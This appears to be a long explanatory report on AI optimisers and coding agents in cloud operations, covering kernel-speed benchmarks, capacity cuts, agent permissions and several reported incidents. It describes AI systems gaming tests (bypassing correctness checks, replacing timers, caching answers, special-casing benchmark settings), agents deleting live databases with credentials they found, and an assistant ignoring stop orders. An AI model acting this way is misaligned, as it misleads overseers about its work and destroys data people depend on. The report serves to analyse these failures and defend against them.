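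Other optimisers decide how much equipment to run. Cloud companies divide each physical server into virtual machines. As customers start and stop these machines, many servers are left with gaps of processor and memory capacity too small to use. *iScheduler* (2026) describes a scheduler trained through reinforcement learning and suggests using it to plan how to move virtual machines onto fewer servers, so that the operator can switch off the empty ones. A mobile operator can similarly save energy by switching off radio cells at night and letting neighbouring cells cover the area. In both cases the optimiser removes idle capacity that the operator may need when something else fails.

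A third kind of agent rewrites code to run faster while giving the same results. Much of the published work concerns kernels, small programs that each perform one mathematical operation on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation. A company may run the same kernel billions of times, so even a small speedup is valuable.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator that runs and scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and a database keeps the best versions as starting points for further changes. The method therefore suits only problems where a program can measure success.

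One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processor capacity is free. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that scores each machine by how well its free processor and memory capacity suit a job, and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

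Google first scored the candidate formulas in a simulator, using past records of jobs and machines. Engineers then tried the winner on recent data that the search had not seen, and after deployment they measured the recovered capacity across the live machines. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine, because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and that change had to pass a separate verification that the circuit still worked correctly.

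AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in Gemini by 23 per cent, and FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5 per cent. The first of these gains shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent, because the kernel accounts for a small part of the work. If a part takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job saves

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

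With $s = 1.23$ and a saving of 0.01, $f$ is about 0.05. An optimiser that measures only the kernel's speed could spend weeks on a kernel that has little effect on the whole workload's running time. AMD's *GEAK v4* describes a system that first profiles the whole workload and rewrites a kernel only if doing so could noticeably speed up the model that uses it. AMD reports that three language models handled 42 to 96 per cent more work after the system's changes.

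Google and AMD produced all of these figures themselves. Google DeepMind's two announcements omit how many changes engineers rejected or later withdrew, so they are evidence that the method can work at scale, but they don't show how often it fails. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use the agent since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), but few have a simulator of their own operations as good as Google's.

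### The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated its own test.

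By 24 February Sakana had issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana has since published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which describes existing kernel tests as exploitable and too uniform, and introduces a stricter one called robust-kbench.

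Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a generated kernel can pass a test without doing anything. The test looks for the answer in memory that still holds a correct result from an earlier calculation, so the kernel appears both correct and extremely fast.

Google's AlphaEvolve and Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer search in much the same way. Google's scheduling result is more credible because engineers also measured the winning formula on live machines, which the search could not influence. Sakana measured its speed-ups in its own tests, and outside analysts could not confirm them.

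Reward hacking of this kind remains common. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares agent-written kernels with the limits of the hardware. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 per cent). The table shows the four most frequent tricks.

| Trick | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than required, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the function that measures the running time | 134 | 3.3% |
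| Moving work to a queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and returning it during the timed run | 67 | 1.6% |

The checks caught only these cases, so the true share could be higher. The least precise calculations may also be the hardest to judge, because a small rounding error that an AI model might tolerate would be unacceptable in a program that calculates customers' bills.

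### How often the faster code is wrong

An honest attempt to speed up a program can also break it. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models produced incorrect code in 10 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. Because that range is so wide, operators would have to measure the rate for their own model and code.

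*SWE-Opt* (2026) tested language models on whole software projects. Even when the models received the relevant files, between 18.6 and 79.4 per cent of their changes preserved the program's behaviour, depending on the model. Most of those correct changes had no effect on running time that the test could distinguish from random variation, and some slowed the program down. The reference solutions, by contrast, made programs about 15 times as fast on most tasks.

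*SWE-Opt* measured models on a benchmark, and an agent that can run and profile its code repeatedly may do better. But on a live service, someone still has to review a change that passes the tests and brings no measurable benefit, and that change may contain a fault the tests missed.

*Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) also found that models improved real software but lagged behind its developers. In one case, a model rewrote a heavily used function so extensively that the system running the program probably stopped applying one of its optimisations, and the program became slower. In other cases, models beat the developers by using a simpler method. Because results vary this much, an operator has to measure each change separately.

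### Fast only on the cases in the test

A change can legitimately pass a test and still fail in use, because the test covers only some of the conditions the program will run under. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimised kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple chip. In each round, a model proposed a new version of a kernel, and the test system kept that version if it scored higher than the current one on a few known settings, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winning kernel on one setting not used in the search.

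Fifty-three of the searches produced a kernel at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the known settings. Sixteen of those gains, or 30 per cent, did not carry over to the new setting. The table gives the speed of five winning kernels relative to the original.

| What the model did | Known settings | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a fast path for one value of a parameter and neglected the others | 8.14× | 0.90× |
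| Wrote a fast path for one problem size | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Rewrote a shared routine that the new setting uses much more heavily | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Put a wrong constant on a path that the test never ran | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| Tuned the method to evenly spread data | 6.87× | 1.02× |

The models received detailed results for the known settings and improved whatever those results measured, although nobody had told them to exploit the test. One model described its fast path as "the benchmark case", even though it had been told to write code that worked for any value.

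The 30 per cent includes two harmless cases, in which the hardware was already at its limit in the new setting, so no kernel could have run faster. It leaves out four winners that passed because the task description mentioned the new setting and the model wrote a special path for it. Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once, on one type of chip, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. In the other 37 cases the gains carried over, sometimes to very different settings.

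An operator might therefore install a kernel that is eight times as fast as the old one on today's requests, and see nothing wrong until customers start using the service differently and the new kernel runs slower than the old one.

### The spare capacity that was not spare

Capacity is a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose a service runs in three zones, which are separate groups of machines with their own power and network connections, and must survive the loss of any one. Each zone has 160 servers, and at the busiest time of day the service needs the full work of 240, so each zone is 50 per cent busy. If one zone fails, the remaining 320 servers are 75 per cent busy.

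An optimiser told to reduce cost finds that half the capacity is idle even at the peak. It removes servers evenly until each of the three zones is 80 per cent busy, which leaves 100 servers per zone. The service still responds normally, and the bill falls by 37.5 per cent. But if a zone fails at the peak, the remaining 200 servers must do the work of 240. At least one request in six then has to wait or fail, and customers who try again add to the load.

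With $n$ equal zones, each busy to a fraction $u$, the loss of one raises the load on the others to

$$u \times \frac{n}{n-1}, \qquad \text{which is at most 1 only if} \quad u \le \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With three zones, servers can safely be at most two thirds busy, which requires 120 servers per zone. This assumes that servers work normally when completely busy. If they slow down above 80 per cent, the safe limit falls to about 53 per cent, which requires 150 servers per zone. In that case, only 30 of the operator's original 480 servers were spare.

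The cost measure improved on every day without a failure, so the operator would not see the mistake in ordinary results. If a zone fails once every two years on average, a 90-day trial has about an 88 per cent chance of passing without a zone failure. If each server costs £10 a day, going from 360 servers to 300 saves another £600 a day, or £438,000 over two years. The operator loses money overall if one failure of the overloaded service costs more than that, but an optimiser that measures only the server bill never counts the cost of the failure.

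Switching off radio cells carries a similar risk. A sleeping cell saves energy every night, but if the neighbour that covers its area fails, callers there have no signal until the sleeping cell starts again. A measure based on energy use and completed calls would show only the saving until the neighbour failed.

### Steering an optimiser through its workload

If an optimiser learns from live traffic, an outsider could try to influence it by sending genuine requests in an unusual pattern. The telemetry would still be accurate, so removing users' text from the logs or comparing two routers' records would not help.

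Experiments have shown that an optimiser's gains can depend heavily on the workload it measured. In one of Gallego's tasks, the program sorts values into groups, and the known settings spread the values evenly. Opus and Gemini produced kernels that were 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the original. When a few values became much more common than the rest, the kernels were only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast. Gallego changed the data himself. An outsider might be able to cause such a change in a live service on purpose, but this is conjecture, and the two examples that follow are hypothetical.

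Consider a database that an optimiser can set up to favour either reading or writing. With the first setting, a read takes 1 millisecond and a write takes 6. With the second, a read takes 3 milliseconds and a write takes 1. If a fraction $r$ of all requests are reads, the average times are

$$\text{favouring reads: } 6 - 5r, \qquad \text{favouring writes: } 1 + 2r$$

The first setting is better when $r$ is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. Ordinary customers send 80 per cent reads, so the optimiser correctly chooses the first setting, and their requests take 2 milliseconds on average. An outsider then starts sending only writes. Once these make up about 11 per cent of all traffic, the share of reads falls below 71 per cent and the optimiser switches. The ordinary customers' requests now take 2.6 milliseconds on average, 30 per cent longer. The outsider has changed the setting for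 everyone, and the switch was the right choice by the optimiser's own measure.

An outsider could also exploit the delay between measuring a load and adapting to it. Suppose a customer who normally sends a fifth of a service's traffic stops for two weeks. The optimiser removes servers until the remaining ones are 80 per cent busy. When the customer returns at full volume, total traffic rises by a quarter and every server is at full capacity, even though no zone has failed. An autoscaler could add servers, but customers would notice the shortage first.

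Both attacks require a lot of traffic, which costs money and may attract attention. They also require some knowledge of what the optimiser measures and how quickly it reacts. An operator can make them harder by limiting how much any one customer counts in the measurements, although an attacker with many accounts could get around that limit.

### Constraints, held-out tests and limits on change

The most direct remedy for the three-zone mistake is to add a constraint beside the objective. If $c_i$ is the capacity of zone $i$ and $L$ is the peak load, the optimiser should solve

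$$\min\ \text{cost}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \sum_{i \ne j} c_i \quad \text{for every zone } j$$

The optimiser would then stop at 360 servers, however much money it could save by going further. The constraint has to be one that the optimiser cannot trade against cost. If the operator instead subtracted a small penalty for lost resilience from the score, a large enough saving could still outweigh the penalty.

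A constraint protects only against failures that someone anticipated. The one above does not cover the case where one zone fails while another is closed for maintenance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided it towards valid solutions. Those experts could inspect a strange result and try again, but an operator may discover a missing constraint during an outage.

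The wording of a constraint matters too. In one of Gallego's tasks, the instructions forbade hard-coding a particular value. The winning kernel read the value at run time, as required, but used its fast path only if the value matched the one in the test.

When an agent rewrites code, a separate program can enforce correctness as a constraint. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model chooses how to reorganise a program's loops, and a compiler checks that each change is legal before making it. This gives a stronger guarantee than comparing outputs, because two programs can give the same outputs on every tested input but differ on others. However, a change can be proved correct without being worthwhile. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) used a program called Alive2 to confirm that a model's changes preserved the meaning of the code, but the resulting programs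 took nearly twice as long on average as those from a conventional tool, mainly because of a few slow cases. Just under 10 per cent ran faster.

Held-out tests, which use conditions that the search never saw, catch the failures that Gallego found, provided they measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels with a neglected path gave correct answers in the new setting but ran slower than the original. Keeping the test setting secret is not enough if a model can predict it. One model wrote a special path for a standard cryptographic size that nobody had mentioned. Gallego recommends varying properties that a model cannot list in advance, such as how the data are distributed.

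Gallego also calculates how little a high score guarantees once an optimiser has used the same test repeatedly. Suppose scores span a range $B$, the test uses $N$ randomly chosen settings, and the optimiser receives $k$ yes-or-no answers about whether a new version beat the old one. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true average score is lower than the measured one by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

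After ten rounds on three settings, with $\beta = 0.05$, $r$ is about $1.33B$. That exceeds the range of possible scores, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the optimiser receives exact measurements instead of yes-or-no answers. A fresh test at the end avoids this problem, but only if the operator does not keep reusing it until something passes.

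Fresh data from live traffic can still miss the same dangers. For the three-zone service, another month without a failure would seem to confirm that 300 servers are enough. If an outsider is shaping the workload, the fresh data will include the outsider's requests too. The operator has to add conditions missing from recent data, for example by simulating the loss of each zone at the busiest hour. Actually switching off a zone is a more realistic test, but engineers may prefer to do it at night. If the load is then half the daytime peak, the two remaining zones will be only 60 per cent busy and the service will pass.

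Safe exploration limits restrict how far and how fast an optimiser may change a live system. They work well when a bad setting quickly slows customers' requests, because the optimiser can notice the damage and reverse a small step. They protect spare capacity much less well, because losing it causes no symptoms. If the optimiser may remove at most 2 per cent of the remaining servers each day, the three-zone service will pass the two-thirds limit on the fifteenth day and be almost 80 per cent busy by the twenty-third, without customers noticing any of the changes. A fixed minimum of 120 servers per zone would prevent this, but someone has to calculate that number and raise it when traffic grows.

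## What an agent is permitted to do and what it can destroy

A fixed minimum of 120 servers per zone protects a service only if the optimiser has no permission to change that number or to shut down the zone in another way. Every limit on an agent depends on the agent's permissions like this, and operators often do not know exactly what their agents are permitted to do. In at least two incidents since December 2025, an agent reportedly destroyed part of a live system using permissions broader than the people in charge had expected.

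### How an agent gets its permissions

An online service decides whether to carry out a request by checking the credential sent with it, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that programs use in place of a password). The check gives the same result whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to run it under an engineer's account. It then inherits all her permissions, including any she collected over years of emergencies and past projects. An operator can instead create a separate account for the agent, as the Kiro team did when it gave its triage agent read-only access. An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. Developers often leave their programs' tokens in scripts and configuration files, and an agent that can read those files and send web requests can use the tokens.

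If $R$ is the set of credentials within the agent's reach, and $P(c)$ is the set of operations that credential $c$ permits, the agent's real authority is

$$\text{authority} = \bigcup_{c \in R} P(c)$$

One forgotten token can therefore greatly expand what an agent can do, without any change to the agent's settings. An agent with a command line seems only to be reading when it opens a configuration file, but if the file contains a powerful token, the agent can now also delete things. This complicates the autonomy levels that Bilal and colleagues define by an agent's tools.

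### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. An autoscaler needs little more than permission to set the number of replicas. An agent meant to repair faults that no rule covers may need almost any permission, and nobody can list beforehand all the ones it will need. Permissions tend to accumulate because the operator notices a missing one as soon as a repair fails, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until the agent misuses it.

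Even a program with only the permissions it needs can use one of them for the wrong purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with a "nearly true" story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run its FORTRAN compiler, which translated their programs into machine code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a protected system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, as Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy* explains. When a customer named the company's billing file for this output, the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the customer could not have changed directly.

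A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for the wrong purpose, either because someone tricks it or because it is mistaken about what it is acting on. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues tricks the agent into using its permissions for an outsider's purposes.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but did not have one. Semgrep, a security company, expects AI agents to multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates", and its *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same remedy for them. An agent asked to repair a test database would receive a capability for only that database. This approach suits tasks with a known target better than outages in which the agent must first find the faulty component. It also fails if the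 agent can obtain a broader credential elsewhere.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the coding agent Kiro had caused an outage at AWS. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

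According to Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, employees also told the newspaper that the agent had the necessary permissions because AWS treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. They said that no second person had approved the changes, although AWS normally required this.

The newspaper also described an earlier outage. According to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, three employees linked it to Q Developer, an Amazon chatbot that helps engineers write code. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

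Amazon replied the next day in a public statement that attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault lay in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Computing, storage and databases continued to work. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

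Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to Landymore.

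The two sides also disagree about where the earlier outage happened. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon had already told the newspaper that both cases were user error.

Much of the Financial Times' account of the December interruption is undisputed. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and that the permissions were too broad. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give a duration, and it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro because it sells the tool to other companies.

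### Access failure or agent failure

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be right. An agent can only delete an environment if its permissions allow it, and it must also choose to do so. In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{outage}) = \Pr(\text{role permits deletion}) \times \Pr(\text{deletion} \mid \text{role permits it})$$

An access control failure raises the first factor and an agent's bad judgement raises the second. Amazon is right that an engineer could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that an engineer was as likely to make it. If an engineer with the misconfigured role would wrongly delete the environment in one of every 10,000 repairs, and an agent in one of every 500, each repair would be 20 times as risky when the agent made it. The total risk would be greater still if the agent also made more repairs.

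Several records could show how much each factor mattered. The access policy would show whether AWS meant the engineer's role to include deletion. A transcript of the session would show what the engineer asked for and what Kiro displayed before it acted. If Kiro normally requests authorisation, broad permissions alone do not explain why that step failed to prevent the outage. Either the engineer approved the deletion, someone had switched the request off, or the request did not make clear what would happen.

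The state of the environment matters too. Engineers often delete and recreate cloud environments because a fresh copy can be easier to trust than a repaired one. If a competent engineer would have chosen the same repair from the same evidence, the agent's judgement was not unusually bad. Amazon could test this by recreating the fault on an isolated copy and repeatedly asking Kiro, and engineers who had not heard of the incident, to fix it. Amazon has not published the internal postmortem mentioned by The Decoder, which may answer some of these questions.

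A similar dispute arose in March 2026. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. In a second public correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed systems that let a user's error have too wide an effect.

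In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the AWS commentator Quinn (2026) saw the two corrections as a sign that Amazon was "coping" rather than informing. Amazon's account of the wiki is still useful evidence, because it shows that the tool didn't need permission to change the website when the engineer who trusted its advice already had that permission.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

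PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry gives the date as 24 April 2026.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He says the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the service used for tests, when it found that two credentials did not match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a volume (a unit of storage) at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

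The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He says he did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the account, including deletion. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the live volume and the backups stored on it, all in nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental desks whose staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped his clients reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

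In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token stored on the user's machine, its access to the whole account, and the immediate deletion. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone, but Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

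Narrower tokens might not have protected the database. As Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, not which operations it allows there. An agent with a project token for managing the live service's web addresses could presumably still have deleted that service's database. The only finer permissions he mentions belong to a separate system for outside applications.

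Accounts of the recovery differ. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane says Railway had recovered the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches PocketOS's position before Railway's recovery, when it was relying on its old backup. Full recovery is more likely, since both the founder and the provider reported that the data were back.

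Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive published their reports. Crane is therefore the only source for some important details, including the agent's task, its instructions and the nine seconds. Railway repeats his claim that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but its records would normally contain only the request, not the conversation that led to it. Crane had stored the token, relied on Railway for his recent backups and consulted lawyers, so he has an interest in who is blamed.

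When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weaker evidence than the headline implies, because a language model generates such an answer afterwards, from the conversation and the question. The answer may be correct, but it does not record how the model chose the action. The commands before the deletion would show whether the agent had checked what the volume contained.

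### Other deletions, and what would have stopped them

A similar deletion occurred in early 2026 while the owner was watching. Alexey Grigorev wanted to move one website onto the same AWS infrastructure as another, DataTalks.Club. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but he did not think separate setups were worth the cost and effort. Both sites then depended on Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy an entire setup from a written description.

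In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) recalls that the agent was removing newly created resources when it proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner alternative to deleting them one at a time. He thought that sounded logical and let it continue. The command destroyed DataTalks.Club's database, servers and network, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. AWS support helped restore the data within about a day.

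In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 original files on his computer in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told the agent to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. In the last, the agent cleared out an old test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, and followed them to the originals. The stored history that could have restored the files was also lost. The developer has since deleted his Reddit post, and nobody appears to have verified his account.

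| Case | Source of the permission | Task | Barrier that would probably have stopped the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than expected | To resolve an issue, according to an employee | A role that could not delete the live environment |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Grigorev, who let the agent run Terraform | To remove newly created resources | Separate accounts for the two sites, or deletion protection on the database |
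| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that Crane had stored for another purpose | Routine work in staging | A token restricted to web addresses |
| Developer's files, September 2026 | The developer's own access to his files | To rebuild a test copy | Read-only access to the originals |

In the last three cases the agent had a legitimate reason to change something nearby, and its permissions also covered the live data. The same may be true of a July case that Antipov (2026) describes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 is newer than the model PocketOS used, so operators should not expect better models alone to remove this problem.

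These cases suggest that the most valuable safeguard is to separate live and test systems strictly, so that credentials for one do not work on the other. A second person's approval is less reliable. Grigorev saw the proposed command and accepted it because he made the same mistake as the agent about what the command would destroy. A reviewer at AWS might have stopped the deletion or thought it a sensible repair. TechTarget treats the AWS outage as a failure to review AI output, but review helps only if the reviewer independently checks what the action will affect.

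In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and its list of failures does not show how many agents did the same work safely. Dramatic deletions also get more publicity than small misconfigurations that an engineer quietly repairs.

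### Why written instructions are not a barrier

Crane's agent had written rules that, by the agent's own account, included not running destructive commands in Git, a program that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants rules enforced by the token system and by the service that carries out the request.

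An instruction is text in the model's input that changes how likely the model is to choose an action. A permission check runs in a separate program after the model has chosen, and it refuses a forbidden request whatever the model wrote. Instructions do help: most of the agents in Shah's tests ran far fewer planted commands when told only to report. But if agents broke a rule once in every thousand times it applied, an operator whose agents faced that rule 200 times a day would see a violation about every five days.

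An instruction can also fail to cover the action that does the damage. The rule the PocketOS agent quoted was about Git commands, and the agent deleted a storage volume through a web request. The agent later treated this as a violation of the rule's spirit, but a model could also interpret the rule as not covering web requests.

An agent that follows its instructions can still cause harm if it is wrong about the facts. If it mistakes a live volume for a staging one, it will not apply a rule against touching live data. The developer in September had clearly told his agent to leave the originals alone, but the agent did not recognise that the junctions led to them. A permission check does not depend on what the agent believes, because it applies to the volume or file that the request would actually change.

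An agent can also fail to follow orders given while it is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected the assistant OpenClaw to her email after it had worked correctly on a test account. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop. Revoking its access to the mailbox would not have required it to obey.

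Technical barriers have gaps too, because each covers only the routes where someone has installed it. Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the agent sent its request to an older interface that had no delay. Railway has since added one there. It also encourages customers to connect agents through a newer server that offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. An agent with a command line could still bypass that server if it found an old account-wide token that the customer had not cancelled, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

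## Whether a bad change can be stopped or undone

An agent can stay within its permissions and still propose a change that would break the service. An operator can try to block such a change before it starts, confine it to a small part of the system, or reverse it afterwards, and each of these safeguards catches different mistakes.

Suppose the online shop's servers connect to two routers, A and B, and store orders in a database. Router A forwards this traffic to B, and B sends it to the database over its own link. When B's link starts to lose packets, the agent proposes to use A's link instead. A would then send its traffic straight to the database, and B would forward its traffic to A.

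### Seven permitted actions

An operator can rule out many bad changes by giving the agent no way to request them. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) applies this idea to microreboots, which restart only the failed part of a system. Services now depend on one another so heavily that even a small restart can cause problems in other services. In traffic records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

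Bindschaedler's agents cannot issue commands. They write plans made up of seven actions, each with a declared way to repeat or reverse it.

| Action | Purpose | Recovery if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Clear a temporary fault | Restart again |
| Drain | Move traffic away from a service | Restore the traffic |
| Restore traffic | End a drain | Drain again |
| Circuit-break | Cut off an unstable service | Reset to the default |
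| Rate-limit | Cap the number of requests | Remove the cap |
| Scale | Add or remove copies of a service | Make the opposite change |
| Roll back configuration | Return to earlier settings | Restore the settings it replaced |

A small trusted program, the microkernel, is the only component that can change the system. It rejects a plan that targets a service outside the affected group, conflicts with other work or exceeds a rate limit. A separate program without a language model works out the affected group from recent traces. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can revise its plan, with up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan.

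None of the seven actions changes a route, so the shop's operator would have to add one. Bindschaedler requires a new action to come with its type of effect, the steps that reverse it, and a list of the resources it locks. The reroute would lock both routers so that no other plan could change them at the same time.

In his tests, an action counted as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10 per cent for over 30 seconds. The live tests in the table used a social-networking application with injected faults.

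| Agent | Harmful, simulated incidents | Harmful, live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77% of 100 | 90% of 30 |
| Seven actions | 24% of 100 | 0% of 30 |
| Seven actions and a reviewing agent | 4% of 100 | 0% of 50 |

No harm occurred in 30 incidents, but the true rate of harm could still be as high as 12 per cent. Bindschaedler attributes the higher rates in the simulation to its deliberately pessimistic design, but unrestricted agents did more harm in the live tests than in the simulation. The agents ran on GPT-4, so a current model might do less damage with unrestricted commands. Because the tests compared the service with its condition just before the agent acted, a repair that achieved nothing counted as harmless.

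The restriction slows recovery. The agents needed about 13 seconds to produce a plan, so services that Kubernetes would have restarted in 10 seconds took 23 seconds to recover.

The microkernel can confirm that the reroute is a permitted action with a defined way to undo it, but not that B's link is at fault. Bindschaedler assumes an agent that makes mistakes but is not malicious, and leaves false telemetry and prompt injection to other defences. Incomplete traces also weaken the check on the affected group. When the tracing system records half of all requests, only 46 per cent of the dependencies between services are visible.

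### Calculating where packets would go

A network verifier, such as Batfish, calculates from the proposed configurations whether packets would still reach the right places. It first reproduces the routing calculations to work out each router's forwarding table, which lists the next stop for each destination. It then sorts packets into groups that every router treats alike, because testing billions of possible addresses one at a time would take too long. For each group, let $f(r)$ be the next stop after router $r$. The verifier follows the sequence

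$$r,\quad f(r),\quad f(f(r)),\quad \ldots$$

until the packets arrive, a router drops them, or a router appears a second time, which means they are going round in a loop. In a network of $n$ routers this takes at most $n$ steps.

The verifier's result covers every packet in the model, whereas a test covers only the packets someone sends. The shop's invariant might be that every server can reach the database. Both the old and new routes satisfy it, so a verifier that checks only the network before and after the change would approve the reroute.

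But the routers do not change at the same instant, and the result depends on which one changes first.

| Moment | A sends to | B sends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | B | Database | Packets take B's lossy link |
| Only B has changed | B | A | Packets loop and never arrive |
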